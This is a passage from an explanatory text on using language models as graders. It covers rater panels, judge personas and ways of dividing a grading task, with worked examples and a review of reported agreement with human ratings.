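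effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Five raters with uncorrelated errors (r = 0) count as five votes. If r is 0.8, they count as about 1.2 votes (5 / 4.2), and if they always make the same errors, they count as one.

### Panels of different models

Using different models is another way to get different errors. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) combined the verdicts of three small models from different companies in *Replacing Judges with Juries*: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The panel checked answers to factual questions against a reference answer. On three question sets, its agreement with human graders (κ) was 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, compared with 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 for GPT-4. GPT-4 cost seven to eight times as much as the panel.

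Much of that advantage came from GPT-4 being a weak judge on this task, at least with this prompt. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its κ on the first set from 0.627 to 0.725, although the instruction badly hurt GPT-3.5. The best single member of the panel scored 0.749, 0.902 and 0.873, so the panel scored slightly higher than it on two sets and lower on the third.

Verga and colleagues also found that judges scored answers from their own model most generously, and that pooling verdicts from different models reduced this bias. Having GPT-3.5 play three roles wouldn't reduce it, because the same model would still be grading its own answers.

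Even different models share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The estimate stayed between about 2.0 and 2.5 votes across other datasets, three prompt wordings and two randomness settings.

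The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But a user needs labelled data to find out which model is best, and in the experiment by Verga and colleagues, the best member changed from one question set to another. So a panel is a reasonable hedge for someone who has no labels.

Adding more models to a panel hardly helps. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) measured how closely a panel's mix of answers matched people's. On three datasets, 32 models did as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people, and the paper estimates that an unlimited number of similar models would do only about 4–6% better. Choosing models for their differences was more useful. In panels of the five or seven most accurate models, replacing one or two strong but redundant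 members with weaker ones raised both diversity and accuracy, the latter by at most 1.1 percentage points. Finding those replacements requires labelled items.

A panel of roles probably provides even fewer independent votes than a panel of models. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, labels varied less between two personas of one model than between two models with the same persona. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) gave six models five kinds of assessor role for judging search results. One kind was deliberately unsuited to the query. For example, a nightclub interior designer judged pages about whether teachers should notify parents of state testing. The labels usually stayed close to those from the same model without a persona. The differences were mostly in strictness, how much evidence a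 page needed and how the model interpreted the query. Smaller models were less stable.

Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the raters share. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored diagnoses by other models. The three agreed so closely that using the median instead of the mean made no clear difference, but together they were consistently stricter than panels of medical experts. The researchers later used 300 expert ratings to calibrate the scores.

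### Personas drawn from documents

A fixed list of roles may leave out what the people affected by a text care about, so some recent systems have a model write the personas. *LLM Agents at the Roundtable* (2025) gives a model an essay and its assignment and has it create suitable graders, such as "Ms. Laura Bennett", an eighth-grade English teacher with ten years' experience. *InnoEval* (2026) judges research ideas with invented reviewers, each with a background, goals, reviewing habits and scores from 1 to 10 for different kinds of knowledge. In both cases the viewpoints come from the model's own assumptions.

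*Multi-Agent-as-Judge* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes its viewpoints from published research instead. A model reads papers about the task and lists the groups involved, what each group cares about and the passage that supports it. For example, it found in a paper on AI reading tools that parents want questions that stimulate creativity and curiosity more than factual recall. The model then merges overlapping groups and writes a persona for each concern, with a name, a job, psychological traits and social relationships. The personas score the text separately, then debate within their group, and the system averages the groups' scores.

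The test covered 70 question-and-answer pairs for children's stories and 102 summaries of medical research. Chen, Lu and colleagues report that their method agreed more closely with expert ratings than *ChatEval* or a single-judge method did. The gain may come more from the criteria in the personas than from the personas themselves, since a designer could put "prefer questions that stimulate curiosity" in an ordinary rubric. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of the personas.

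*Sycamore* (2026), a system for evaluating data visualisations, restricts its personas further. Each one can draw only on excerpts from a documented set of real users and must cite the participants it relies on. If the system finds no relevant excerpt, the persona gives a fixed non-answer. These restrictions make invented opinions easier to catch, though a participant's real comment about one chart may still be a poor guide to what they would think of another.

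### Standing in for a population

Suppose a company wants to know how helpful its users find a health chatbot. Most of its users are over 50, but most of the people who rated the chatbot were younger crowdworkers. One cheap option is to give the judge demographic personas, telling it to answer as a 68-year-old woman and then as other kinds of user. However, Mohtadi and colleagues cite several studies in which personas did not reliably reproduce the variety found among real raters.

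Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, use persona ratings only as a clue and correct them with human ratings. The method trains two models. A predictor estimates the rating a person would give, using the persona rating, the person's characteristics and the text. A weighting model estimates how much each human rating should count to make the raters resemble the users. The estimate is then:

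average prediction for the users + weighted average of (human rating − prediction) for the raters

Suppose a company has 100 human ratings on a 1–5 scale, and 40% of its users are under 50 and 60% are over 50.

| | Under 50 | Over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings collected | 80 | 20 |
| Average human rating | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Average prediction | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Share of users | 40% | 60% |
| Weight per rating | 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5 | 0.60 / 0.20 = 3 |

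If users in each age group would rate the chatbot as the raters in that group did, the true average is 0.4 × 4.0 + 0.6 × 3.0 = 3.4. The plain average of the human ratings is 3.8, because too many of the raters are younger people. The average prediction for the users is 0.4 × 4.2 + 0.6 × 3.5 = 3.78, because the predicted ratings are too high for both groups.

The correction measures that generosity on the people who gave ratings. Predictions were 0.2 too high for the younger raters and 0.5 too high for the older ones, so the weighted average error is (80 × 0.5 × −0.2 + 20 × 3 × −0.5) / 100 = −0.38. Adding this to 3.78 gives 3.40, the true average.

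"Doubly robust" means only one of the two models has to be good. In the example, the predictor was wrong, but the weights were right and corrected the estimate. If the predictor had given 4.0 and 3.0, its errors would have averaged zero in each group, and the weights would not have mattered. If both are wrong, the estimate is wrong too. With the generous predictor and a weight of 1 for everyone, the result is 3.52.

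The full method also handles raters who skip questions. If half the older raters refuse to rate a sensitive reply, each older rating that remains counts double. To keep the check fair, the method trains the models on one part of the human data and computes the correction on another, then rotates the parts.

The correction assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics rate alike in both groups. If older crowdworkers are healthier than the chatbot's older users, and health affects the ratings but nobody recorded it, the correction will miss the difference. It also needs some human ratings from every kind of user. When one kind has few ratings, the large weights on them make the estimate noisy.

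In tests on three wholly or partly simulated datasets, averages of persona ratings alone and of human ratings alone both gave misleading confidence intervals. The combined estimate stayed reliable under more sampling bias than competing methods did. Because Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues controlled the quality of the persona ratings, the results support the correction but don't show that LLM personas are realistic. The method estimates an average for a group, so it doesn't make the judge's verdict on any single text more accurate.

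### Judges with personalities

A persona can also include personality traits. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested the "Big Five" traits from psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They had a model write one prompt for a high level of each trait and one for a low level, giving ten personalities. The low-agreeableness judge, for instance, was blunt, sceptical and quick to point out flaws. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3, then graded search results from 0 to 3 with each personality and with none, and rated their confidence in each grade from 0 to 100.

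Giving the judge a personality low in agreeableness raised κ modestly for every model on all three test collections, for example from 0.275 to 0.308 for DeepSeek-v3 on one and from 0.246 to 0.283 for GPT-4o-mini on another. High agreeableness and high openness rarely helped, and the effects of most other traits depended on the model.

Judges assigned low conscientiousness scored higher on the confidence measure than judges with no personality in all 24 combinations of model, prompt and collection. The measure is the harmonic mean of the average confidence in correct grades and 1 minus the average confidence in wrong ones. But lower confidence alone can raise this score. A judge that reports 95% confidence in every grade scores about 0.10, and one that reports 60% scores 0.48, though neither can tell its correct grades from its wrong ones. Low conscientiousness made judges less confident even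 when they were right, so a general drop in confidence could account for much of the improvement.

Chen, Fang and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine the grades and confidence ratings from all eleven conditions, using human labels for 10% of a fourth collection. With GPT-4o-mini, the classifier reached a κ of 0.371, against 0.343 for the best single personality. The single judge had not learned from human labels, so the labels may explain the gain better than the mix of personalities does.

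### "Harsh but fair"

A designer can ask the judge directly to be strict. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a University of Idaho blog post, Overton had the open model GPT-OSS grade 400 explanations from each of four models on nine criteria. The scores bunched near the top of the five-point scale. Overton then added three lines to the prompt, beginning with "Act as an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator".

Average scores fell on nearly every criterion, and scores became more spread out. Relevance stayed at or near 5, while coherence fell by about 0.4 to 0.5 points for three of the models and from 4.86 to 3.63 for GPT-OSS, which was grading its own explanations. A wider spread can help when most texts get top marks, because a judge that gives everything a 5 can't rank the texts. But Overton had no human scores to compare against, so the judge may have found real flaws or just scored more harshly.

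Strictness alone can change κ, as it may have done in Zhang and Li's politeness test. Suppose a judge sorts 100 texts into weak, middling and strong, and two groups of people decide which pass.

| Judge's view | Texts | Passed by strict people | Passed by generous people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 2 | 4 |
| Middling | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Strong | 30 | 27 | 29 |

With a lenient prompt, the judge passes the middling and strong texts and agrees with the strict people on 71 texts (κ = 0.45). With a harsh prompt, it passes only the strong texts, and agreement rises to 89 (κ = 0.75). The same change lowers its agreement with the generous people from 89 texts (κ = 0.77) to 71 (κ = 0.45). The judge sorts the texts the same way in all four cases.

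This may be what happened with low agreeableness. Chen, Fang and colleagues suggest that training models to please people makes them generous graders, and that a disagreeable persona makes them stricter. On their three collections, people had marked between 56% and 72% of the passages irrelevant, so a judge that was too generous could agree with them considerably more by marking more passages irrelevant. The researchers also say the persona helps the judge distinguish between levels of relevance, but a higher κ doesn't establish that.

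Rank correlation is a better test because it ignores a uniform shift in scores. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a designer can have the judge give scores under both prompts, choose the best pass mark for each on labelled texts, and compare the two prompts on new ones. If the plain prompt then does equally well, moving the pass mark achieves the same result as the harsh persona.

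## How can a grading task be divided?

A designer can divide a grading task into steps, criteria, yes-or-no questions or parts of the text. Each division needs an aggregation rule, which turns the smaller judgements into one score. A judge that finds the same faults in a text can give it very different scores depending on the division and the aggregation rule.

The topicality and trustworthiness scores that helped so much in the search experiment by Thomas and colleagues divided the grading task very simply. GPT-4 produced both scores and the overall grade in one call, using its own method to combine the two scores.

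An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. Here is a short news item:

> Millbrook's council voted 7–2 on Tuesday to close Bridge Street to cars from May. Shopkeepers had warned that they would lose trade. The council will review the closure after six months.

And here is a summary of it:

> Millbrook's council voted 7–2 to close Bridge Street to cars. The closure starts in March. Shopkeepers had warned that they would lose trade.

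The summary is clearly written, but it gives the wrong month and leaves out the review. The judge's scores for it are also invented, on the assumption that the judge detects both faults whenever the method makes that possible.

### Steps within one call

The smallest change is to keep a single score and tell the judge how to reach it. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, had the model write those instructions itself:

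1. A designer writes a description of the task and a definition of one criterion, such as coherence, with a scale from 1 to 5.
2. The model reads both and writes a list of evaluation steps, which serves for every text.
3. The judge gets the description, the definition, the steps, the article and the summary, and returns only a score.
4. A program averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it.

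This takes one call to write the steps and then one call per text for each criterion.

For coherence, the model wrote three steps: find the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score. The second step goes beyond the definition, which was only about structure and organisation, so a summary that omits a key point could lose marks for coherence. G-Eval divides only the instructions, not the judgement, because the judge returns just a score and never writes down what it found at each step.

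The weighted average in step 4 is there to prevent ties. Liu, Iter and colleagues noticed that models usually return whole numbers, even when the prompt asks for decimals, and that one number, such as 3, often dominates. But before a model writes a score, it computes a probability for everything it could write next, and those probabilities contain more detail:

score = Σ p(s) × s

Here s is a possible score and p(s) is its probability. Suppose the judge rates the overall quality of the Millbrook summary and gives a probability of 0.15 to a 2, 0.60 to a 3 and 0.25 to a 4:

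0.15 × 2 + 0.60 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.1

A summary with probabilities of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35 would score 3.3. Without the weighting, both would probably get a 3.

The formula works only if the probabilities of the allowed scores add up to 1. If 10% of the probability goes to something else, such as the first word of a sentence, the result is 10% too low. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) corrects for this by dividing by the total probability of the allowed scores. It then divides the result by the maximum score to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, but on a 1–5 scale even the worst text would get 0.2. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 instead uses the full range and turns 3.1 into 0.53.

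GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so Liu, Iter and colleagues sampled 20 answers for each score and used each answer's share as its probability. With the probabilities above, an average of 20 answers would typically be off by about 0.14. Sampling is unnecessary when the provider supplies the probabilities. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses GPT-4o's probabilities to rate responses from 0 to 100, so if the judge assigns 60% probability to a score of 30 and 40% to a score of 40, the final score is 34.

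Averaging also hides a judge's uncertainty. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 and one that splits it equally between 1 and 5 both produce a 3.

### One criterion at a time

Saha, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation*, divided the choice between two answers by criterion:

1. Branch: the model reads the question, but not the answers, and lists up to five criteria with a short description of each.
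2. Solve: in a separate call for each criterion, the judge scores both answers from 1 to 5 on that criterion alone.
3. Merge: a program adds up each answer's scores, and the higher total wins.
4. The judge repeats the scoring with the answers swapped, and only a win in both orders counts.

With five criteria, this takes ten scoring calls and one call to write the criteria. In another version of the merge step, the model reads all the scores and explanations and gives the verdict itself.

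The model writes new criteria for each question, so they can suit the subject. It often chose clarity, relevance and creativity for writing questions, and efficiency, correctness and readability for coding questions. The criteria can also overlap. "Accuracy" and "correctness" were both among the most common for coding, and a judge using both would penalise the same bug twice.

Saha and colleagues point out that asking one question several times and taking a majority vote is a special case of their method, in which every branch is the same. Giving each branch a different criterion is supposed to make the extra calls more useful, as is giving each simulated rater a different role.

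The same scores can also be used to grade a single text. Suppose the criteria are accuracy, coverage and clarity, and the Millbrook summary gets 2, 3 and 5. Its average is 3.33, or 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A plain sum treats every criterion as equally important. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose and Aggregate*, had the model set weights as well:

1. The designer supplies the criteria, or the model proposes a fixed number of them after reading the question.
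2. The judge scores both answers on each criterion.
3. The model reads the question again, without the answers, and gives each criterion a percentage weight.
4. A program multiplies the scores by the weights, adds them up and picks the answer with the higher total.

For five criteria, this takes five scoring calls, one call to propose the criteria and at least one to set the weights. The model sets the weights without seeing the answers because people usually design rubrics that way. A program does the arithmetic because language models can get sums wrong.

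Setting weights for each question makes sense when questions have different requirements. For one test question, the answer must give an opinion on hand dryers in the voice of Sheldon from *The Big Bang Theory*, without openings such as "As Sheldon". Following instructions probably deserves more weight there than in an ordinary request for an opinion. For the Millbrook summary, weights of 50% for accuracy, 30% for coverage and 20% for clarity would give a score of 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.9, or 0.48 on the 0–1 scale.

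### Weights learned from human scores

The model's idea of what matters may differ from people's. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *HD-Eval*, therefore learned the weights from human scores, and used a tree of criteria instead of a list:

1. The designer starts with criteria that people have already scored, such as the naturalness and coherence of a chatbot's replies.
2. A model splits each criterion into up to four narrower ones and defines them. Coherence might become topic relevance, logical flow and consistency with the context.
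3. The judge scores a set of human-rated texts on every criterion, with one call per score. Each prompt names both the narrow criterion and the broader one above it.
4. A small statistical model, the aggregator, learns to predict the human scores from the judge's scores.
5. A program measures how much each narrow criterion contributes to the predictions, and the language model splits the most useful ones again.
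6. The aggregator learns again from all three layers. For a new text, the judge scores every criterion and the aggregator turns those scores into final ones.

To measure a criterion's contribution, the program shuffles that criterion's scores among the texts and checks how much worse the predictions become. If they stay the same, the criterion adds nothing. This selection reduces the number of calls. Without it, four criteria that each split into four, and then into four again, would require 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 scores per text.

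In the Millbrook example, suppose the aggregator has learned from newspaper editors who care a great deal about errors, and weights accuracy at 60%, coverage at 30% and clarity at 10%. The summary then scores 2.6, or 0.40 on the 0–1 scale.

An aggregator fitted to people's scores learns the criteria they applied, which may differ from those in the rubric. In the chatbot data, factual correctness and richness of content helped predict people's scores for every quality they rated. If people tend to rate accurate replies as more natural, the aggregator will also give those replies higher naturalness scores. This improves agreement with those people but makes it less clear what a naturalness score means.

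### A list of yes-or-no questions

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, replaced the scale with a checklist:

1. People divide a criterion into narrower aspects. For fluency, these include formatting, grammar, completeness and readability.
2. They write yes-or-no questions about each aspect, such as whether all the words are spelled correctly. "Yes" always means better.
3. A model adds more questions. Some cover new ground, such as whether any sentence is incomplete, and others are more specific, such as whether names are spelled correctly.
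4. A model removes questions that repeat others or belong to a different criterion.
5. The judge answers all the questions for a criterion in one call, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

People wrote four questions about the fluency of news summaries, the model added 35, and filtering removed four, leaving 35. The four criteria had 113 questions in total, so making one call per criterion instead of one per question saves a lot of money. Grading 1,600 summaries cost about $66 with GPT-4 Turbo and $1.30 with GPT-4o-mini. Lee and colleagues kept people in charge of the aspects because a model working alone often confused criteria, such as coherence with fluency.

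A short checklist for the Millbrook summary might look like this:

| Criterion | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Are the people and organisations correct? | Yes |
| Accuracy | Are the places correct? | Yes |
| Accuracy | Are the dates correct? | No |
| Coverage | Does it include the council's decision? | Yes |
| Coverage | Does it include the main objection? | Yes |
| Coverage | Does it include what happens next? | No |
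| Clarity | Is every sentence grammatical? | Yes |
| Clarity | Can someone follow it without the article? | Yes |

Six of the eight answers are "yes", so the score is 0.75.

Asking more questions about one quality implicitly gives it more weight in the score. If a model added ten questions about spelling and grammar, and the answer to each was "yes", the score would rise to 16/18, or 0.89, although the summary hadn't changed. CheckEval limits this problem by scoring each criterion separately, but it can still happen within a criterion if some aspects have more questions than others.

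A yes-or-no answer also can't express degree, so one wrong date and five wrong dates get the same "no". Lee and colleagues give the example of a long text that starts well and becomes unclear halfway through. They also found that very weak chatbot replies often got uniformly low scores for groundedness, which made it hard to tell bad replies from worse ones.

### Sentence by sentence, fact by fact

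The judge can also keep the same question and apply it to smaller pieces of the text. Ke, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *DecompEval*, did this with sentences:

1. The designer writes a yes-or-no question about the whole text, such as whether a reply is coherent given the conversation so far.
2. The judge answers the question for the first sentence. The answer is "yes" if the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no".
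3. The judge does the same for each later sentence, with the earlier questions and answers in the prompt.
4. The judge answers the original question about the whole text, with all the earlier answers in the prompt.

The score comes from the probabilities in the last step:

score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.24 and "no" has 0.56, the score is 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.30. A text with three sentences needs four sequential calls. Earlier answers may help with later ones, but a mistake can spread to them, just as one simulated rater's vote can influence the next.

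For some criteria, Ke and colleagues scored each sentence separately and then combined the scores. They averaged the scores for a summary's fluency and its consistency with the article, and summed them for how engaging a chatbot's reply was. Summing favors longer replies, since two dull sentences can outscore one good one.

Suppose the three Millbrook sentences get 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90 for consistency, an average of 0.65. The missing review doesn't affect this score, because the judge only checks sentences that are there. *Divide-Conquer-Reasoning for Consistency Evaluation and Automatic Improvement of Large Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues) compares each sentence of one text with the whole of another, so its method has the same limit. To find omissions, a judge has to start from a list of what the text should contain.

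In *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) check in both directions. They built their method, DeCE, for legal questions, such as whether buying a competitor for $2 billion triggers an antitrust filing in California. For each question, lawyers had written a reference answer that separated required information, such as the applicable law, from helpful information, such as supporting cases.

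1. For precision, the judge lists the factual claims in an answer and checks whether the reference answer supports each one.
2. For recall, the judge turns the required information into a list of requirements and checks whether the answer meets each one.

precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer

recall = requirements met / all requirements

The judge has to list the claims in every answer, but it can reuse the requirements for all answers to the same question. The 224 questions in the test had 979 requirements, or about four each.

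Suppose a Millbrook editor requires the closure, its start date and the review, and treats the rest as helpful. The summary makes four claims: the closure, the 7–2 vote, the March start and the shopkeepers' warning. The article supports all of them except the March start, so precision is 0.75. The summary meets only one of the three requirements, the closure, so recall is 0.33. The wrong month lowers both scores, and the missing review lowers only recall.

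Precision here measures support, not truth. If a lawyer cites a valid case that the reference answer leaves out, the judge counts it as an error. That is one reason why Yu, Seedat and colleagues combine the two scores with a formula that gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

For the Millbrook summary, F2 is 0.38.

### The same summary under each method

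The table compares the results. The call counts exclude calls for steps, lists and weights that the judge can reuse for other summaries of the article, and they assume a separate call for each check in DeCE.

| Method | Judge's answers | Calls | Score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval, overall quality | Most likely 3 out of 5 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Three criteria, equal weights | 2, 3 and 5 out of 5 | 3 | 0.58 |
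| Three criteria, weights set by the model | 2, 3 and 5 out of 5 | 3 | 0.48 |
| Three criteria, weights fitted to editors' scores | 2, 3 and 5 out of 5 | 3 | 0.40 |
| CheckEval, all questions together | 6 of 8 "yes" | 3 | 0.75 |
| DecompEval, consistency only | 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90 | 3 | 0.65 |
| DeCE precision | 3 of 4 claims supported | 5 | 0.75 |
| DeCE recall | 1 of 3 requirements met | 3 | 0.33 |
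| DeCE F2 | Both of the above | 8 | 0.38 |

The wrong month affects one of eight questions, one of four claims or one of three sentences, so how much it lowers the score depends on how finely the method divides the text or the rubric. A pass mark of 0.6 would pass the summary under CheckEval, DecompEval and DeCE precision but fail it under the other methods, so a pass mark chosen for one method may not suit another.

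The choice of method can also change which of two summaries scores higher. Suppose a second summary is the same but adds a true, unimportant fourth sentence, "The vote took place on Tuesday." If that sentence gets 0.95 for consistency, the DecompEval average rises from 0.65 to 0.73, and DeCE precision rises from 0.75 to 0.80. DeCE recall stays at 0.33, and a judge that scores the whole summary might lower its score for including a trivial detail.

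### Combining the answers

An aggregation rule makes an assumption about how qualities combine, even when the designer hasn't thought about it.

| Rule | Where it appears | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average or sum | Branch-Solve-Merge, CheckEval | All items matter equally, and a strength can make up for a weakness |
| Weights fixed before grading | Decompose and Aggregate | Someone can tell what matters before reading the answers |
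| Weights fitted to human scores | HD-Eval | Those scores show what matters, and new texts resemble the old ones |
| Every item must pass | Lists of strict requirements | Nothing can make up for a single failure |
| Final judgement by the model | DecompEval, one version of Branch-Solve-Merge | The model weighs the answers much as people would |

Suppose the Millbrook summary scores 2 for accuracy, 3 for coverage and 5 for clarity, and a clumsier summary scores 4, 3 and 3. Both average 3.33. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the clumsier summary scores 3.5 and the Millbrook summary 2.9. If every criterion needs at least a 3, only the clumsier summary passes.

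Weights change how much each quality counts, but good prose can still make up for a wrong date. With those weights, 2.5 extra points for clarity cancel out one lost point for accuracy. The same trade-off occurs with fitted weights if the aggregator is a linear regression, which adds up weighted scores. Liu, Yang and colleagues also tried decision trees and small neural networks, which can learn rules such as "clarity counts only if the text is accurate". But a more flexible aggregator usually needs more human scores and may learn the quirks of the people who gave them.

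Lee and colleagues fitted a weight to each CheckEval question, using a fifth of the summaries in their test, but found no reliable gain over counting all questions equally. The weights may have made little difference because many of the questions covered the same few aspects.

Requiring every item to pass makes sense when each one is essential, as with safety checks on a medical answer, but it is much stricter than averaging. In a separate experiment, Saha and colleagues had models write short stories that included ten given concepts. With Branch-Solve-Merge, stories by LLaMA-2-70B left out 14.7% of the concepts on average, but only 28% of the stories included all ten. The rule also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each good item, it will reject 40% of texts that deserve to pass all ten items.

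F2 is stricter than an average of precision and recall but less strict than a pass rule. An answer with perfect precision and zero recall would average 0.5, but its F2 is 0. A high score on one measure can still offset a somewhat low score on the other.

Leaving the final judgement to the model is the most flexible option. The model can let one fault override everything else, as when a summary describes the wrong article. But nobody can inspect the rule it uses, and that rule may change from one text to the next. Liu, Yang and colleagues object that this approach reintroduces the model's biases and ignores what people value. When Li, Liu and colleagues replaced their weighted sum with a final score from the model, agreement with people usually fell.

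### Why designers divide the task

One reason to divide a grading task is that broad scores are ambiguous. Lee and colleagues argue that nothing clearly separates a 3 from a 4 for a quality such as coherence, so different models set the boundary differently. A question about spelling leaves less room for interpretation. But dividing a criterion doesn't always remove the ambiguity. One of their questions asks whether the overall message is clear and easy to understand, which is still a matter of degree.

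Designers also hope that a judge will do better with less to consider at once. Saha and colleagues give this reason for using separate calls, and add that dividing the task should reduce the judge's preference for long answers. If length is one of five criteria, it counts only once, provided it doesn't also influence the other four scores. The idea that judges do better with less to consider doesn't fit CheckEval well, because its judge answers dozens of questions in one call. In a pilot test, Lee and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between asking the questions together and one at a time. If checklists help, it may be because the questions are clearer, not because the judge has less to consider.

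Both arguments depend on the parts adding up to the whole. Liu, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may not divide into parts that do. A summary could state that shopkeepers feared losing trade and then that the council will review the closure. Both sentences are true, but together they imply that the council agreed to a review because of the shopkeepers, which isn't in the article. A judge that checks one sentence at a time could easily miss this.

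The most practical reason to divide a grading task is that people can inspect the smaller judgements. A judge choosing between two answers can agree with people by luck or for a bad reason, and Li, Liu and colleagues point out that the verdict alone wouldn't show this. Separate judgements show which sentence or requirement lowered the text's score, although a person still has to check whether the judge was right.

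Separate precision and recall scores can also show developers what to fix. In the legal test by Yu, Seedat and colleagues, answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median recall of about 1 but a median precision of about 0.42. A smaller model trained on legal texts had a median precision of about 0.50 but lower recall. This suggests that Gemini's developers should look for unsupported claims and the smaller model's developers for omissions. Gemini's developers would first need to check how many of the "unsupported" claims were valid points missing from the reference answers.

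## Does dividing the task improve agreement?

Most papers that propose a way to divide the grading task report better agreement with people. These gains overstate the benefit of dividing the task, partly because some of the judges that divided it had also learned from human scores, while the judges they were compared with had not. When both judges have the same information, dividing the task can help or hurt agreement, depending on what the judge divides and what the human graders wanted.

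### The reported gains

The table shows the correlation (Pearson's r or Spearman's ρ) between judges' scores and human ratings. The news summaries come from SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries that people rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The chatbot replies come from a similar set, Topical-Chat.

| Method | Judge | Texts | Undivided | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval's written steps | GPT-4 | News summaries | ρ = 0.500 | ρ = 0.514 |
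| HD-Eval | GPT-4 | News summaries | r = 0.538 | r = 0.617 |
| HD-Eval | GPT-4 | Chatbot replies | r = 0.567 | r = 0.616 |
| CheckEval | Average of 12 models | News summaries | ρ = 0.40 | ρ = 0.48 |
| CheckEval | Average of 12 models | Chatbot replies | ρ = 0.48 | ρ = 0.55 |
| DeCE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Legal answers | r = 0.35 | r = 0.78 |

Two methods for choosing between answers also did well. Saha, Levy and colleagues report that Branch-Solve-Merge raised agreement with people by up to 26%. *DnA-Eval* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of *Decompose and Aggregate*, reports improvements of up to 39.6%. Both figures are the best result among several models or test sets, so the typical gain was smaller.

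DeCE has the largest gain in the table. Yu, Seedat and colleagues graded 100 legal answers (five models' answers to 20 questions) in several ways and compared the results with lawyers' grades. The judge that didn't divide the task gave each answer one score from 0 to 4. Both this judge and DeCE had the reference answer, and neither learned from human grades.

However, the lawyers had also graded recall and precision separately, and Yu, Seedat and colleagues combined those grades with the same F2 formula that DeCE uses. That favors a judge that scores the two separately and combines them over one that gives an overall impression. F2 also favors DeCE by giving more weight to recall. They chose it partly because DeCE's recall scores matched the lawyers' better (r = 0.80) than its precision scores did (0.69).

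Three other methods that separate precision from recall did little better than the single score when tested against the same standard. G-Eval reached 0.42 and GPTScore, a similar method, reached 0.48 when they scored precision and recall separately. RAGChecker, which splits both texts into claims and checks them in both directions, reached 0.38. Separating precision from recall therefore can't explain most of DeCE's lead. DeCE more likely did better because it turns the information lawyers had marked as required into a list for each question, while RAGChecker treats all claims alike.

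CheckEval has the broadest test. Lee and colleagues compared the method with G-Eval, which gives one score per criterion, on 12 models from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4 Turbo. CheckEval's scores correlated better with human ratings for all 12 models on news summaries, for 10 on chatbot replies, and for nine on a third dataset about the factual consistency of summaries.

Most of the gain on summaries came from Mistral-Small, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o, which did badly with G-Eval. Their correlations rose by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.04 for the other nine models. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.52.

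CheckEval also had a finer scale than G-Eval in this comparison. Lee and colleagues took one G-Eval answer per text, without the averaging its designers had added to prevent ties. CheckEval's score is the share of "yes" answers to about 30 questions, which rarely produces ties. To check whether this difference mattered, they averaged three G-Eval answers from Mistral-Large on chatbot replies, and the correlation didn't change. But Mistral-Large was already the strongest judge on that set, so the check is weak evidence about the models that gained most.

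### Judges that agree with each other

Lee and colleagues also report that CheckEval raised agreement between judge models by 0.45. Agreement here means that different models, such as GPT-4o and Llama, give the same text the same result, which is separate from how well their scores correlate with people's.

The figure of 0.45 matches the average rise in α over six groupings of the models, such as large models and GPT models. Across all 12 models together, κ rose by 0.29 on summaries (from 0.19 to 0.48) and by 0.11 on chatbot replies (from 0.34 to 0.45). Part of that rise comes from the answer format, since two judges are more likely to agree on yes or no than on a five-point scale. When the researchers converted G-Eval's scores to pass or fail, its κ rose to 0.28 on summaries and about 0.39 on replies. The format therefore accounts for about a third of the rise in κ on summaries and over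 a third on replies.

Judges can agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. If 12 judges grade an essay's coherence by checking whether every word is spelled correctly, they will agree almost perfectly, but their grades won't measure coherence. A clear question makes judges consistent even if it isn't the question the human graders were answering.

CheckEval's results for separate criteria show the difference. The table gives the 12 judges' average correlation with people on news summaries and the κ among the judges.

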